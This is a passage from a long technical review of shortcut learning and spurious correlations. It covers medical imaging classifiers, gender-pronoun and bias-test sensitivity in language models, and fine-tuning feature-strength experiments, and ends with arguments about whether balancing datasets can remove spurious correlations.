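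Compton and colleagues checked whether the models were relying on the hospital by looking separately at the patients this shortcut would help and those it would harm. If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, the shortcut gives the right answer for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and the wrong answer for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 combinations with a loss, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest.

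Worst-group accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. Its median was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart. A model that chooses the likelier of two answers will miss most cases of a rare disease, even if its probabilities are correct. In the oedema example, the same sign leads to a diagnosis at one hospital and a missed case at the other. Adding a hospital with few cases can make a model report the disease less often everywhere. A lower score therefore shows that the model serves one group of patients worse, but its probabilities may still be correct.

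Compton and colleagues then equalised the disease rates by discarding scans, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower rate. The pneumonia rate is 6.8% at MIMIC and 1.3% at the NIH, so equalising them means removing about four in five of the NIH's scans without pneumonia. Of the 47 combinations where adding a hospital had reduced accuracy, 45 improved, but only 33 of those became better than the model trained on one hospital. Of the 61 where it had helped, 26 got worse.

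The researchers attribute many of these losses to the discarded scans. Equalising lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of combinations, but in 16% when they held dataset size fixed. The remaining losses show that equal disease rates do not guarantee a better model.

### When age and sex are evidence

Unlike the hospital, a patient's age or sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. Breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignores sex loses evidence, but one that gives sex too much weight will miss the disease in men. Counterfactual invariance is hard to apply here because changing a patient's age would also change the rest of the body.

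Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) propose a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added an age-predicting output to a network that detects disease. During training, they varied how strongly this second output influenced the features that both outputs share. Positive settings made the network encode more information about age, and negative settings made it encode less. They trained the model five times at each of 25 settings, producing 125 versions.

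For each version, Brown and colleagues measured how well a simple predictor could recover age from the shared features, and how much the model's error rates varied with the patient's age. If the versions that encode more age information also have error rates that vary more with age, they take this as a sign of a shortcut. They tried the method on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using the NIH scans. They also removed some training scans to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion.

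| Training scans | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation between age encoding and uneven errors | AUC of ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.882 |
| Stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.67 | 0.901 |
| Ages matched | Close to 0 | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |

(The signs are reversed from the paper, which measures age encoding by the size of the prediction error.)

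Finding that a model encodes age does not show that it relies on age to make diagnoses. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the ages were matched and by 47% when age and disease were strongly linked. Being able to identify a scan's hospital from a model's internal features is likewise weak evidence, on its own, that the model uses the hospital in its diagnoses. Compton and colleagues could do this almost perfectly with every disease model they trained, including models that had never seen scans from the hospitals being identified.

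The test result was less clear for a model that diagnoses acne from pictures of skin. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. But the correlation between encoding and uneven errors was not significant, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause of those errors. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was 0.18 (*p* = 0.07), only slightly weaker than the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the quality of the labels may vary.

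Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of age, or another such attribute, that makes errors more uneven without considerably improving performance. The user decides what counts as considerable. For effusion, errors were slightly more even in versions of the model with less age information, but overall accuracy was lower, so the developer has to choose between the two. For enlarged hearts, the researchers found versions that relied less on race and treated Black and white patients more equally with no loss of accuracy. However, removing information about age could also remove signs of disease that vary with age.

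Other researchers decide in advance that an attribute should not influence the prediction. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, treat sex as a confounder when detecting effusion and compare methods for separating it from the features that indicate the disease. Methods that combined this separation with rebalancing the training data performed best. Such a benchmark can show which method best removes an attribute's influence, but it is based on the assumption that removing it is right.

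Even when a model uses context accurately, it can cause errors if the doctor uses the same context as well. Suppose the odds of a disease are twice as high in men, and a model's score already reflects this. A doctor who then doubles the odds again because the patient is a man has counted the same evidence twice. The same could happen with portable scanners, which are often used when a patient is too unstable to travel to the radiology department. That instability is relevant to the diagnosis, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knows about it.

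### Interpreting results from a new hospital

Testing a model at another hospital can show whether it works there without showing why. If its AUC there is 0.70, an AUC of 0.995 elsewhere gives the staff no reason to trust it. Finding the cause is harder because patients, machines and labels usually change together. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate of pneumonia. Most of its scans came from portable machines used on very ill inpatients, and its labelling software counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A model trained there may do worse elsewhere because the patients are healthier, because "pneumonia" is labelled slightly differently, or because the model learned to recognise a scanner.

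Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which was also the source of its training data, and 0.67 on the second. A similar drop between two hospitals would therefore be weak evidence that the change of hospital caused it.

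Good results can be equally hard to interpret. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) describes a model developed with X-rays and CT scans of 87,231 patients from 19 countries. In cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of a dataset for testing, the model detected more than 98% of COVID-19 cases, and its performance was stable across regions. But cross-validation is an in-distribution test unless all the images from each hospital are kept in the same split. If some hospitals contributed mostly infected patients and others mostly uninfected ones, a model that recognised the hospitals could score well in every country.

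Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many hospitals a model was tested at. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so scans that show the condition often show the drain too. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. This correlation comes from standard medical practice and may hold at every hospital, but in an emergency department the model could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

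## What tests on large language models show

Each classifier in the hospital studies learned from scans that people had labelled for one purpose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start with much broader training. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or a missing word, in an enormous collection of text. They then train most models further on example answers and on people's ratings of the models' answers. Users later set the task in a prompt, so the same model may rate reviews for one person and answer geography questions for another.

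No single dataset represents all these tasks, so an in-distribution test is much less informative. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text held out from training, but a good result wouldn't show that the model rates reviews correctly. A correlation in the text may also help with one prompt and cause errors on another.

The prompt may also leave the task underspecified, with too little information to determine one right answer. If a user asks for a story about a nurse, "she" and "he" are both acceptable. McMilin (2024) points out in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that many words would usually continue a text naturally, but training rewards only the one that the original writer used.

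### Pronouns that the sentence leaves open

McMilin calls a task unspecified if the input contains nothing that causes the correct answer. For example, no word in "In 1953, … was a teenager" reveals the person's gender. This differs from shortcut learning, where the input does determine the answer but another feature is easier to learn. On an unspecified task, a model may rely on any correlation in its training text, including one between dates and pronouns.

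Such a correlation can arise from selection, like the link between film genre and rating in a dataset that includes only widely reviewed films. Suppose an encyclopedia covers 90 men and 10 women who were teenagers in 1850, and 60 men and 40 women who were teenagers in 1990. About half of all teenagers were girls in both years, but in the encyclopedia the date predicts the pronoun. A model that gives "he" a 90% probability for 1850 is right if its task is to predict the encyclopedia's text, but wrong if its task is to guess the gender of an ordinary teenager.

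McMilin tested for these correlations by inserting dates and places into sentences about people at various stages of life. The models ranged from BERT to GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. In the BERT and GPT families, the probabilities of male and female pronouns changed with the date and the place. The largest models had more than a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, but size had little effect on the strength of the correlation. Further training on example answers and human ratings appeared to have a larger effect.

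The same correlation can be used to detect that a prompt is underspecified. McMilin put an early date and then a late date into the same sentence and measured how much the pronoun probabilities changed. If the sentence specifies the person's gender, the date should make no difference. The table shows the change in percentage points for two models, RoBERTa-large and a version of GPT-3.5 trained on example answers.

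| Sentence | Gender settled? | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor told the man that … would be at risk without the vaccination | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The doctor told the patient that … would be at risk without the vaccination | No | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| The doctor told the man that … would be on vacation next week | No | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| The doctor told the woman that … would be on vacation next week | No | 18.8 | 19.0 |

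In the last two sentences, the missing pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. McMilin counted a sentence as unspecified if the movement exceeded half a point, and applied this rule to 480 sentences about 60 occupations. For both models in the table, the detection rates for specified and unspecified sentences averaged about 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method depends on the model having the correlation, because if the model's guesses don't vary with the date, an underspecified sentence will look specified. On simpler sentences with only one person, GPT-3.5's average rose to 96%, but RoBERTa-large's fell to 57%, mostly because the date still changed its answers when the sentence gave the gender.

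### Measuring gender bias or measuring the test

If a model's guess can depend on an incidental date, it may also depend on the wording of a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined this possibility in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* by asking six open models about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and comparing the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".

They varied two things about each prompt: whether it mentioned gender, and whether it gave an explicit instruction or question. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind", for example, and another "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind". To compare the pronoun probabilities *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> under two prompts, they calculated

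$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

where *g* runs over the three pronouns. The shift is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. If "he" falls from 80% to 30% and "they" rises from 10% to 60%, the shift is 0.5.

For most models the average shift was about 0.5. The formula measures how much probability moved, not how often the most likely pronoun changed, though Gao and Kreiss interpret the result as a change of pronoun in roughly half of the cases. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though not for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that looked more like a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models.

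The researchers also repeated two published tests of gender bias and changed the prompts slightly to make gender more prominent. The measured bias shifted significantly in both tests and sometimes reversed direction. A single score from either test is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats gender in ordinary use.

Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned a different pattern of answers from the bias tests in their training text. They stress that this needn't involve any awareness of being tested. The prompts also set different tasks, since few people would answer a request for "the word" that comes to mind with a pronoun. The models' pronoun preferences in that setting may therefore be weak evidence of the people they would imagine. However, a literal reading of the prompt can't easily explain the rise of "they", the only ungendered option.

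It is also unclear which answers count as biased. Most people with moustaches are men, so "he" is a reasonable guess for a person with a moustache, though "they" is safer. Long hair is weaker evidence of gender. A test that treats every departure from equal probabilities as bias would mark a model wrong for using real evidence.

### Code in Spanish, prose in English

Experimenters can control the correlation by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small dataset. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. Every passage in X contained computer code and was in Spanish, and every passage in Y was ordinary prose in English. When they then tested the model on English passages with code and Spanish passages without it, the model sorted them by language.

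This is an error only if the developer wanted to detect code, and the labels X and Y gave no hint of that.

To study which of two such rules a model prefers, the researchers repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including sentence length, emotional tone and false statements. For features *A* and *B*, they took the test passages on which the two features disagree. They averaged the logarithm of the model's odds for the label that *A* indicates over the label that *B* indicates. They called this average the feature difference, *d<sub>AB</sub>*, and found that one number per feature, its feature strength *s*, predicts it fairly well:

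$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work similarly, in that each player has one number and any two players' numbers can be used to predict the result of their match. A difference of 3 in strength corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. When the researchers calculated the strengths without a given pair, they could still correctly predict in 92.4% of cases which of its two features the fine-tuned model would follow.

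Language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a passage, which both affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. One fine-tuned model had to sort passages by either emotional tone or truthfulness, and it sorted an entirely false passage about clockwork engines driving the tides by its flat tone, at odds of about 270 to 1. A classifier that developers train to detect lies could likewise learn to sort by any difference in style between its true and false examples.

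When the prompt named the weaker feature, the fine-tuned model usually moved towards using it. This worked much less well for probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Naming the feature changed the model's answers but hardly changed how the model represented the passage.

A feature's strength can depend on how it is paired with other features. When confident passages were also happy and hesitant ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the researchers reversed the pairing, it learned confidence. If two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data could change which one the model used. The researcher who wrote up the work gave its overall account about an 80% chance of being correct, and was most concerned about the passages, nearly all of which came from a language model.

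### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

Africa and Mani (2026) created a similar conflict in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but with a prompt that stated the task. They filtered restaurant reviews to keep only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. They fine-tuned open models on 2,019 of these reviews, with instructions to output the sentiment as a number from 0 to 4. The test set contained 4,279 counter-examples, such as negative reviews that mention ambiance.

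On average, the fine-tuned models followed the false pattern on 40.3% of the counter-examples. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes about ambiguous reviews. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the intended fault, which may have raised the average.

Ambiance predicted the label perfectly in the training reviews, just as Spanish did in the experiment with code, yet the models usually did not follow it. The prompt probably explains part of the difference, because it asked for sentiment, which the models could already recognise from their earlier training. A mention of ambiance is also only a small part of a review, whereas language affects the whole passage. The two experiments used different models and measures, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

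The study mainly tested consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers. For example, developers may generate several answers to a question, select the one with the highest model confidence, and train the model on it. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, five methods of this kind left reliance on ambiance almost unchanged on average. This is unsurprising, since a model can follow a wrong rule consistently. In models with 70 billion parameters, reliance fell by an average of 25.5 percentage points, but this result comes from only ten runs with two models and a single random seed.

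### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A language model can also treat the grammar of a question as a clue to its answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and it correctly answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar sequence of adverbs, verbs and nouns.

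For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely so that it did not reveal the subject. They then tested the models on the same facts, using both the usual pattern and one from another subject. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models gave the original answer.

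| Change to the wording | 1 billion parameters, usual pattern | 1 billion, other subject's pattern | 13 billion, usual pattern | 13 billion, other subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| New sentence structure, same meaning | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

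The first row is good evidence of a shortcut. Both patterns express the same vague relationship between the same two names, but changing the pattern cut the success rate by more than half. The antonym results show that the models often overlooked a change of meaning. But the grammatical pattern alone was not enough, because random words in that pattern usually produced a wrong answer. The question about Paris sitting clouded is therefore a poor guide to how these fine-tuned models usually behaved.

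Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned. When they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at rating the sentiment of short messages was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But they had no access to its training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. A prompt that worked once tends to work again after a small change, so this comparison would probably show a gap even without a link between grammar and subject. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm what it was trained on. They did not test models that reason at length before answering.

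### Causal questions with essential text removed

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, using CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which others, gives some probabilities, and asks for a conclusion. Since the program can always produce new questions, memorising old ones should not help much.

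The questions nevertheless contain patterns. One type asks whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. Suppose 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the others. This doesn't prove that the treatment works, because doctors may have given it to healthier patients, and a sound analysis has to account for that. But in CLadder, comparing two of the given percentages nearly always gives the right answer to this type of question. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It answered 87% correctly.

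Many recent language models score above 90%. To find out whether such scores require causal reasoning, the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of which variables influence which. This lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

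Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned superficial patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. But as with partial-input baselines, a high score without the essential text does not show that a model ignores that text when it is present. A model that can reason about causes might still guess from the percentages when it is given nothing else.

Other tests come closer to showing what the models use on complete or nearly complete questions. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated attempts from 100% to about 0%, although the word didn't affect the correct answer. Leading models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with similar phrasing, where chance is 50%. The random forest scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench has its own superficial patterns, which the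 language models evidently weren't using. These results make it hard to accept a high CLadder score as proof of general causal reasoning, but they don't prove that the models can't reason about causes, since a low score on one benchmark may also come from the wording of its questions.

### Cues in images and their captions

Models trained on captioned pictures have a related problem. *SAGE* (2025) describes how a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" names the bird but not the land behind it. The model learns to match the caption with the whole picture, so it can come to associate "landbird" with the scenery. It may then mislabel a waterbird standing on land.

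*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) searched for such errors in real pictures. The researchers collected questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, then used human and machine checks and artificial images to identify which errors came from spurious correlations. They found 124 types and built a benchmark with one realistic and ten artificial examples of each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

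The researchers built the benchmark from known failures, so that figure does not measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use. It does show that other models of the time made many of the same errors as GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, with improvement even on types of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. The models' usual training had therefore not brought out all of their ability to use the rest of the picture.

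### What changes with stronger models

As models have improved, they have relied less on some shortcuts. RoBERTa-large relied much less on the word-overlap rule than BERT-base did. In the experiment on sentence patterns, the largest model handled a new sentence structure far better than the smallest, at least when training had not tied that structure to another subject. In the experiments on feature strength, a model with 27 billion parameters gave more weight to harmful advice than the one with 1.7 billion, though the weight given to lying and flattery increased less.

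Other correlations barely changed with model size, including both the link between dates and pronouns, and OLMo-2's reliance on each subject's usual sentence pattern. Among newer models, GPT-5 still misjudged whether objects were present when they didn't fit the scene, and the leading models of 2026 scored above chance on causal questions that lacked the necessary numbers.

A stronger model can use evidence that a weaker one misses, such as the grammar of a sentence. But it still can't tell the gender of an unnamed teenager, or whether a developer who labelled passages X and Y was interested in code or in Spanish, unless the prompt or further examples provide that information.

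Higher accuracy is also a poor sign that a shortcut has disappeared, as GPT-3's falling attentiveness on MNLI showed. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none tracked any one shortcut through every generation up to the newest models. The evidence therefore supports conclusions about particular shortcuts, but not about how quickly shortcuts in general are disappearing.

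## Arguments that changing the data is not enough

When a feature predicts the label in a dataset but not in the task, developers can balance the dataset by adding, removing or reweighting examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation from a language dataset, and that it removes some correlations that developers should want to keep. They accept that it also removes some harmful correlations and can make models more reliable on new data.

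Developers balance datasets mainly by adding or removing examples. For VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, they gave every question, such as "Who is wearing glasses?", a second image with a different answer. In adversarial filtering, developers train a model on the dataset and delete the examples it solves easily.

### From single words to whole texts

Schwartz and Stanovsky start from a training set of four two-word reviews.

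| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

In these reviews, as in those built from "truly" and "hardly", no single word predicts the sentiment, but a model can score 100% by memorising the four pairs. Given "not very good", such a model matches the pair "very good" and outputs "positive". Given "good" alone, it has no pair to match and can only guess.

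Schwartz and Stanovsky contrast this model with one that learns what the words mean. However, the four reviews do not determine the correct meanings either. Suppose a model treats "good" as an insult and "bad" as praise, treats "very" as reversing them, and ignores "not". It labels all four reviews correctly but gets both "not very good" and "good" wrong. Balancing has removed the evidence that "good" is normally praise. A fifth review consisting only of the word "good" would have supplied it.

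A developer could also balance pairs of words, for example by adding "not very good" as a negative review to offset "very good", but combinations of three words would then predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky see no natural place to stop, because a wider context can reverse the meaning of a phrase just as negation or sarcasm can reverse that of a word.

Balancing every combination of features leaves a model nothing to learn. One example is the function XOR, which is 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match.

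| First digit | Second digit | Correct label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four examples, neither digit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, developers must add a copy of each example with the opposite label. Every pair then appears once with each label, so no rule can be right more than half the time. The same happens in any dataset if developers balance combinations up to the length of its longest text, because each whole text is then one of the combinations.

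This extreme is less of a problem than it looks because all four added labels are false. A collector who accepts only correct labels could not build such a dataset unless the texts were ambiguous. A middle case is also mathematically possible. If the label records whether three digits contain an odd number of 1s, every digit and every pair of digits can be balanced across the labels, but all three digits together still determine the label.

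Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a language dataset can have such a middle ground, with no spurious correlations but enough left to learn from, and whether a balancing algorithm could find it. The prospects look poor for SNLI, where the 28,000 different words form about 392 million pairs, far too many to balance with 570,000 examples.

### Datasets and models in an arms race

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the history of language benchmarks as an arms race. Developers filter a dataset until current models do badly on it, larger models solve it within a year or two, and developers filter the next dataset more aggressively. They give scores for six datasets.

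| Dataset | First baseline | Later model | Year of later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% | 2019 |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% | 2021 |
| DROP | 47 F<sub>1</sub> | 88 F<sub>1</sub> | 2020 |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% | 2021 |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% | 2021 |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% | 2020 |

They interpret the gains as a sign that stronger models find subtler correlations. The scores alone do not show this, because a model that had become better at the task itself would also score higher. HellaSwag provides separate evidence, since the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options alone reached 87%. Plenty of clues remained in that dataset even though its builders had filtered it.

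Filtering a dataset with a model that could exploit every pattern in it would leave only the examples that model could not solve. These examples would contain no pattern for that model to learn, and many would probably have wrong labels or no clear answer.

Test builders still replace questions that models have mastered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, dropped such questions in October 2026, and most models' scores fell. But a question can become easy because models have learned the fact, so replacing it is not evidence that models used shortcuts.

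### Correlations that readers need

Schwartz and Stanovsky also claim that a perfectly balanced dataset would be undesirable even if someone could build it. Their example is the question of who the president of the United States is. Without further context, the sensible answer in 2022 was Joe Biden. In a conversation about 2019 it is Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of the television drama *The West Wing* it is Josiah Bartlet. A competent reader has a default answer and abandons it when the context calls for a different one.

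Common sense similarly depends on knowing what is usually true. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, though not if they wanted something else. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, so readers have to infer the rest from what is usually true. If a dataset contained as many disappointed recipients as happy ones, a model could not learn from it that gifts usually please people.

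Gardner and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a test of understanding must remove even the link between the word "amazing" and praise, and they want balanced data for evaluation and, "presumably", for training.

Their argument is sound for tests. A test of reading comprehension that uses stories about gifts should include many disappointed recipients, or a model that always answers "happy" will do well. But if every story describes the recipient's reaction, a fully balanced test cannot detect whether a model lacks a default for how people usually react to gifts. Testing both comprehension and this default requires some stories that make the reaction clear and others that leave it open.

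For training, Schwartz and Stanovsky have the stronger argument when users will leave out context. But the model may keep its default even when the context contradicts it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), provides some evidence of this. In 21.9% of the 648 cases where a model failed a task on all three attempts, it had acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied, which was the largest of eight categories of failure. However, a language model sorted the cases, and an agent's assumption may not come from a correlation in its training data.

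Defaults can also go out of date, as the 2022 answer about the president has. Some are wrong from the start, such as the common belief that Istanbul, Turkey's largest city, is its capital. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, which they think developers should discourage models from using as defaults. They write that balancing is desirable in these cases, but no more complete than in others.

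### When small edits cancel a bias

Developers can edit a dataset's examples instead of filtering them. Gardner and colleagues worked out when editing cancels the bias of a single word. They start with the dataset from their biased collector, in which 1/(2 − *r*) of the reviews containing the word are positive. An editor draws reviews from this dataset, changes each one slightly and relabels it.

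Let *s* be the chance that an edit flips the label and *e* the chance that it adds or removes the word. According to their proof, the word stops predicting the label in the edited reviews exactly when

$$\frac{1+e}{s} = 2$$

A small edit leaves most words unchanged, so *e* is usually close to 0 and *s* should be about one half. Suppose that 60 of 90 reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If the editor keeps the word and flips the labels of half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, 30 of the 60 stay positive and 15 of the other 30 become positive, so 45 of the 90 are now positive. If the editor flips every label, only 30 are positive and the bias is reversed.

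The formula is wrong for larger values of *e* because the last step of the proof contains an algebraic error. If every edit adds or removes the word, *e* is 1, and all the edited reviews that contain the word come from reviews that lacked it. The labels of those original reviews were already evenly split, so any value of *s* works, but the formula requires *s* to be 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the correct condition for any *e* below 1 is that *s* equals one half. The practical advice still holds because the two conditions agree when *e* is small.

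Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of edited examples. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, (1 + *e*)/*s* averaged 1.94, so about half the edits flipped the answer. Many words in the original questions were correlated with one answer, but almost none were significantly so after editing. In the IMDb film reviews, the ratio was about 1, so nearly every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews had about as much single-word bias overall as the originals.

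A developer who adds the edited reviews to the originals needs a different value of *s*. With every label flipped, the combined set has 60 + 30 positive reviews out of 180, an even split. With half flipped, it has 60 + 45, or 58%. The IMDb edits would therefore work well as a supplement, at least for words the editors did not change. VQA 2.0 relies on the same principle, since its builders kept each question and changed the answer.

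Neither approach helps with the words that editors use to change the label. An editor who turns praise into criticism may replace "amazing" with "awful", so each word still appears with its usual label. Editors also have habits, as the original writers did, and Gardner and colleagues warn that large edited datasets are unlikely to be free of artifacts.

### Which rule the learner picks

The second benefit of edits has more to do with the learner than with word counts. Gardner and colleagues point out that an ordinary dataset rarely contains a pair of examples that differ in just one feature. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, and only about 2% of the examples in a random sample of 1,000 would belong to such a pair. The data therefore contain little evidence that one small change can reverse the label. A rule that ignores small changes may fit every example,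 and a training method that favours simple rules may produce it.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work on this preference, in which networks relied on simple features over complex ones even when the simple features predicted the label less well. One explanation is "gradient starvation". Once a network has learned an easy feature, its remaining errors are small and do little to make it learn others. But training methods that do not use gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones.

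Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study what happens when most of the training data contain the shortcut. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on each example changes the network's output on every other example. From it they can calculate which patterns in the labels the network will learn fastest.

Suppose that photographs of waterbirds and landbirds form four clusters. Birds on their usual backgrounds make up two clusters, each with 47.5% of the pictures, and birds on unusual backgrounds make up two more, each with 2.5%. Lim and colleagues prove that a simple linear network learns the directions of the large clusters first. They also calculate how much each cluster influences the trained network. If the centres of the clusters are equally far from zero and point in unrelated directions, then in suitable units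 a cluster that makes up a share π of the data gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi}$$

where *v* measures how widely the pictures scatter around their centres.

| Scatter (*v*) | Weight of a 47.5% cluster | Weight of a 2.5% cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10 |

If the pictures in each cluster were nearly identical, the network would give the rare clusters almost as much weight as the common ones, but with realistic variation it gives them far less. Longer training does not help, because this imbalance is still there when training has finished.

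Earlier researchers attributed shortcuts to a tendency of training to push the network's outputs as far as possible from the boundary between classes. Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance remains even under a strong penalty against this, so that tendency cannot be the only cause.

The proofs cover linear networks and idealised clusters. The researchers also tested ResNet-18, an image network, on photographs of birds and faces, and found that the shortcut labels matched the fast-learning patterns better than the true labels did. But they had identified those shortcut labels from the network's own predictions, so it is unsurprising that the network had learned them.

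This result also partly supports balancing, because the formula would give the four clusters equal weights if they were the same size. A developer who knows which groups to balance can therefore counteract this cause of shortcuts, but balancing does not counteract a preference for features that are easier to detect. In the fine-tuning experiment with code and Spanish, the model followed the stronger feature even though both predicted the label perfectly.

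The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as trying to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total number of bits for a rule is the length of its description plus the extra bits needed for each of *N* examples. Three rules for naming an animal illustrate this.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits wasted per example |
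|---|---|---|
| Look only at the background | 100 | 0.30 |
| Look only at the animal | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Work out where the photograph was taken and combine everything | 5,000 | 0 |

With fewer than 3,600 examples, the learner uses the background rule. Between 3,600 and 80,000, it uses the animal rule. Beyond that, it has enough data to use a complicated rule that may fail at a new site. Marty and colleagues call the middle range a "robustness window", and neural networks trained on artificially altered pictures of digits went through the same sequence of rules as the theory predicted. The window depends on the size of the dataset, unlike the middle ground that Schwartz and Stanovsky asked about, which depends on how balanced the dataset is. Developers would rarely know where the window lies in a real task.

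People show a similar preference. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a rule with exceptions. By the third block of trials, 47.6% were using the rule alone and 25.4% were using it with its exceptions. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but participants were much more likely to learn the exceptions after first using the rule alone. Teaching the rule first and the exceptions later substantially reduced the bias, so the order of the examples can matter as well as their balance.

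*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and that the choice of language is part of the learner's bias. For a network that processes textures easily, grass may be simpler than the outline of a cow, while for a person the outline may be simpler.

### Richer context, abstaining and asking

Schwartz and Stanovsky propose several alternatives to balancing, none of which they present as new. The first is to train models on richer contexts, with more examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. A model could then keep the link between "amazing" and praise while learning which contexts reverse it.

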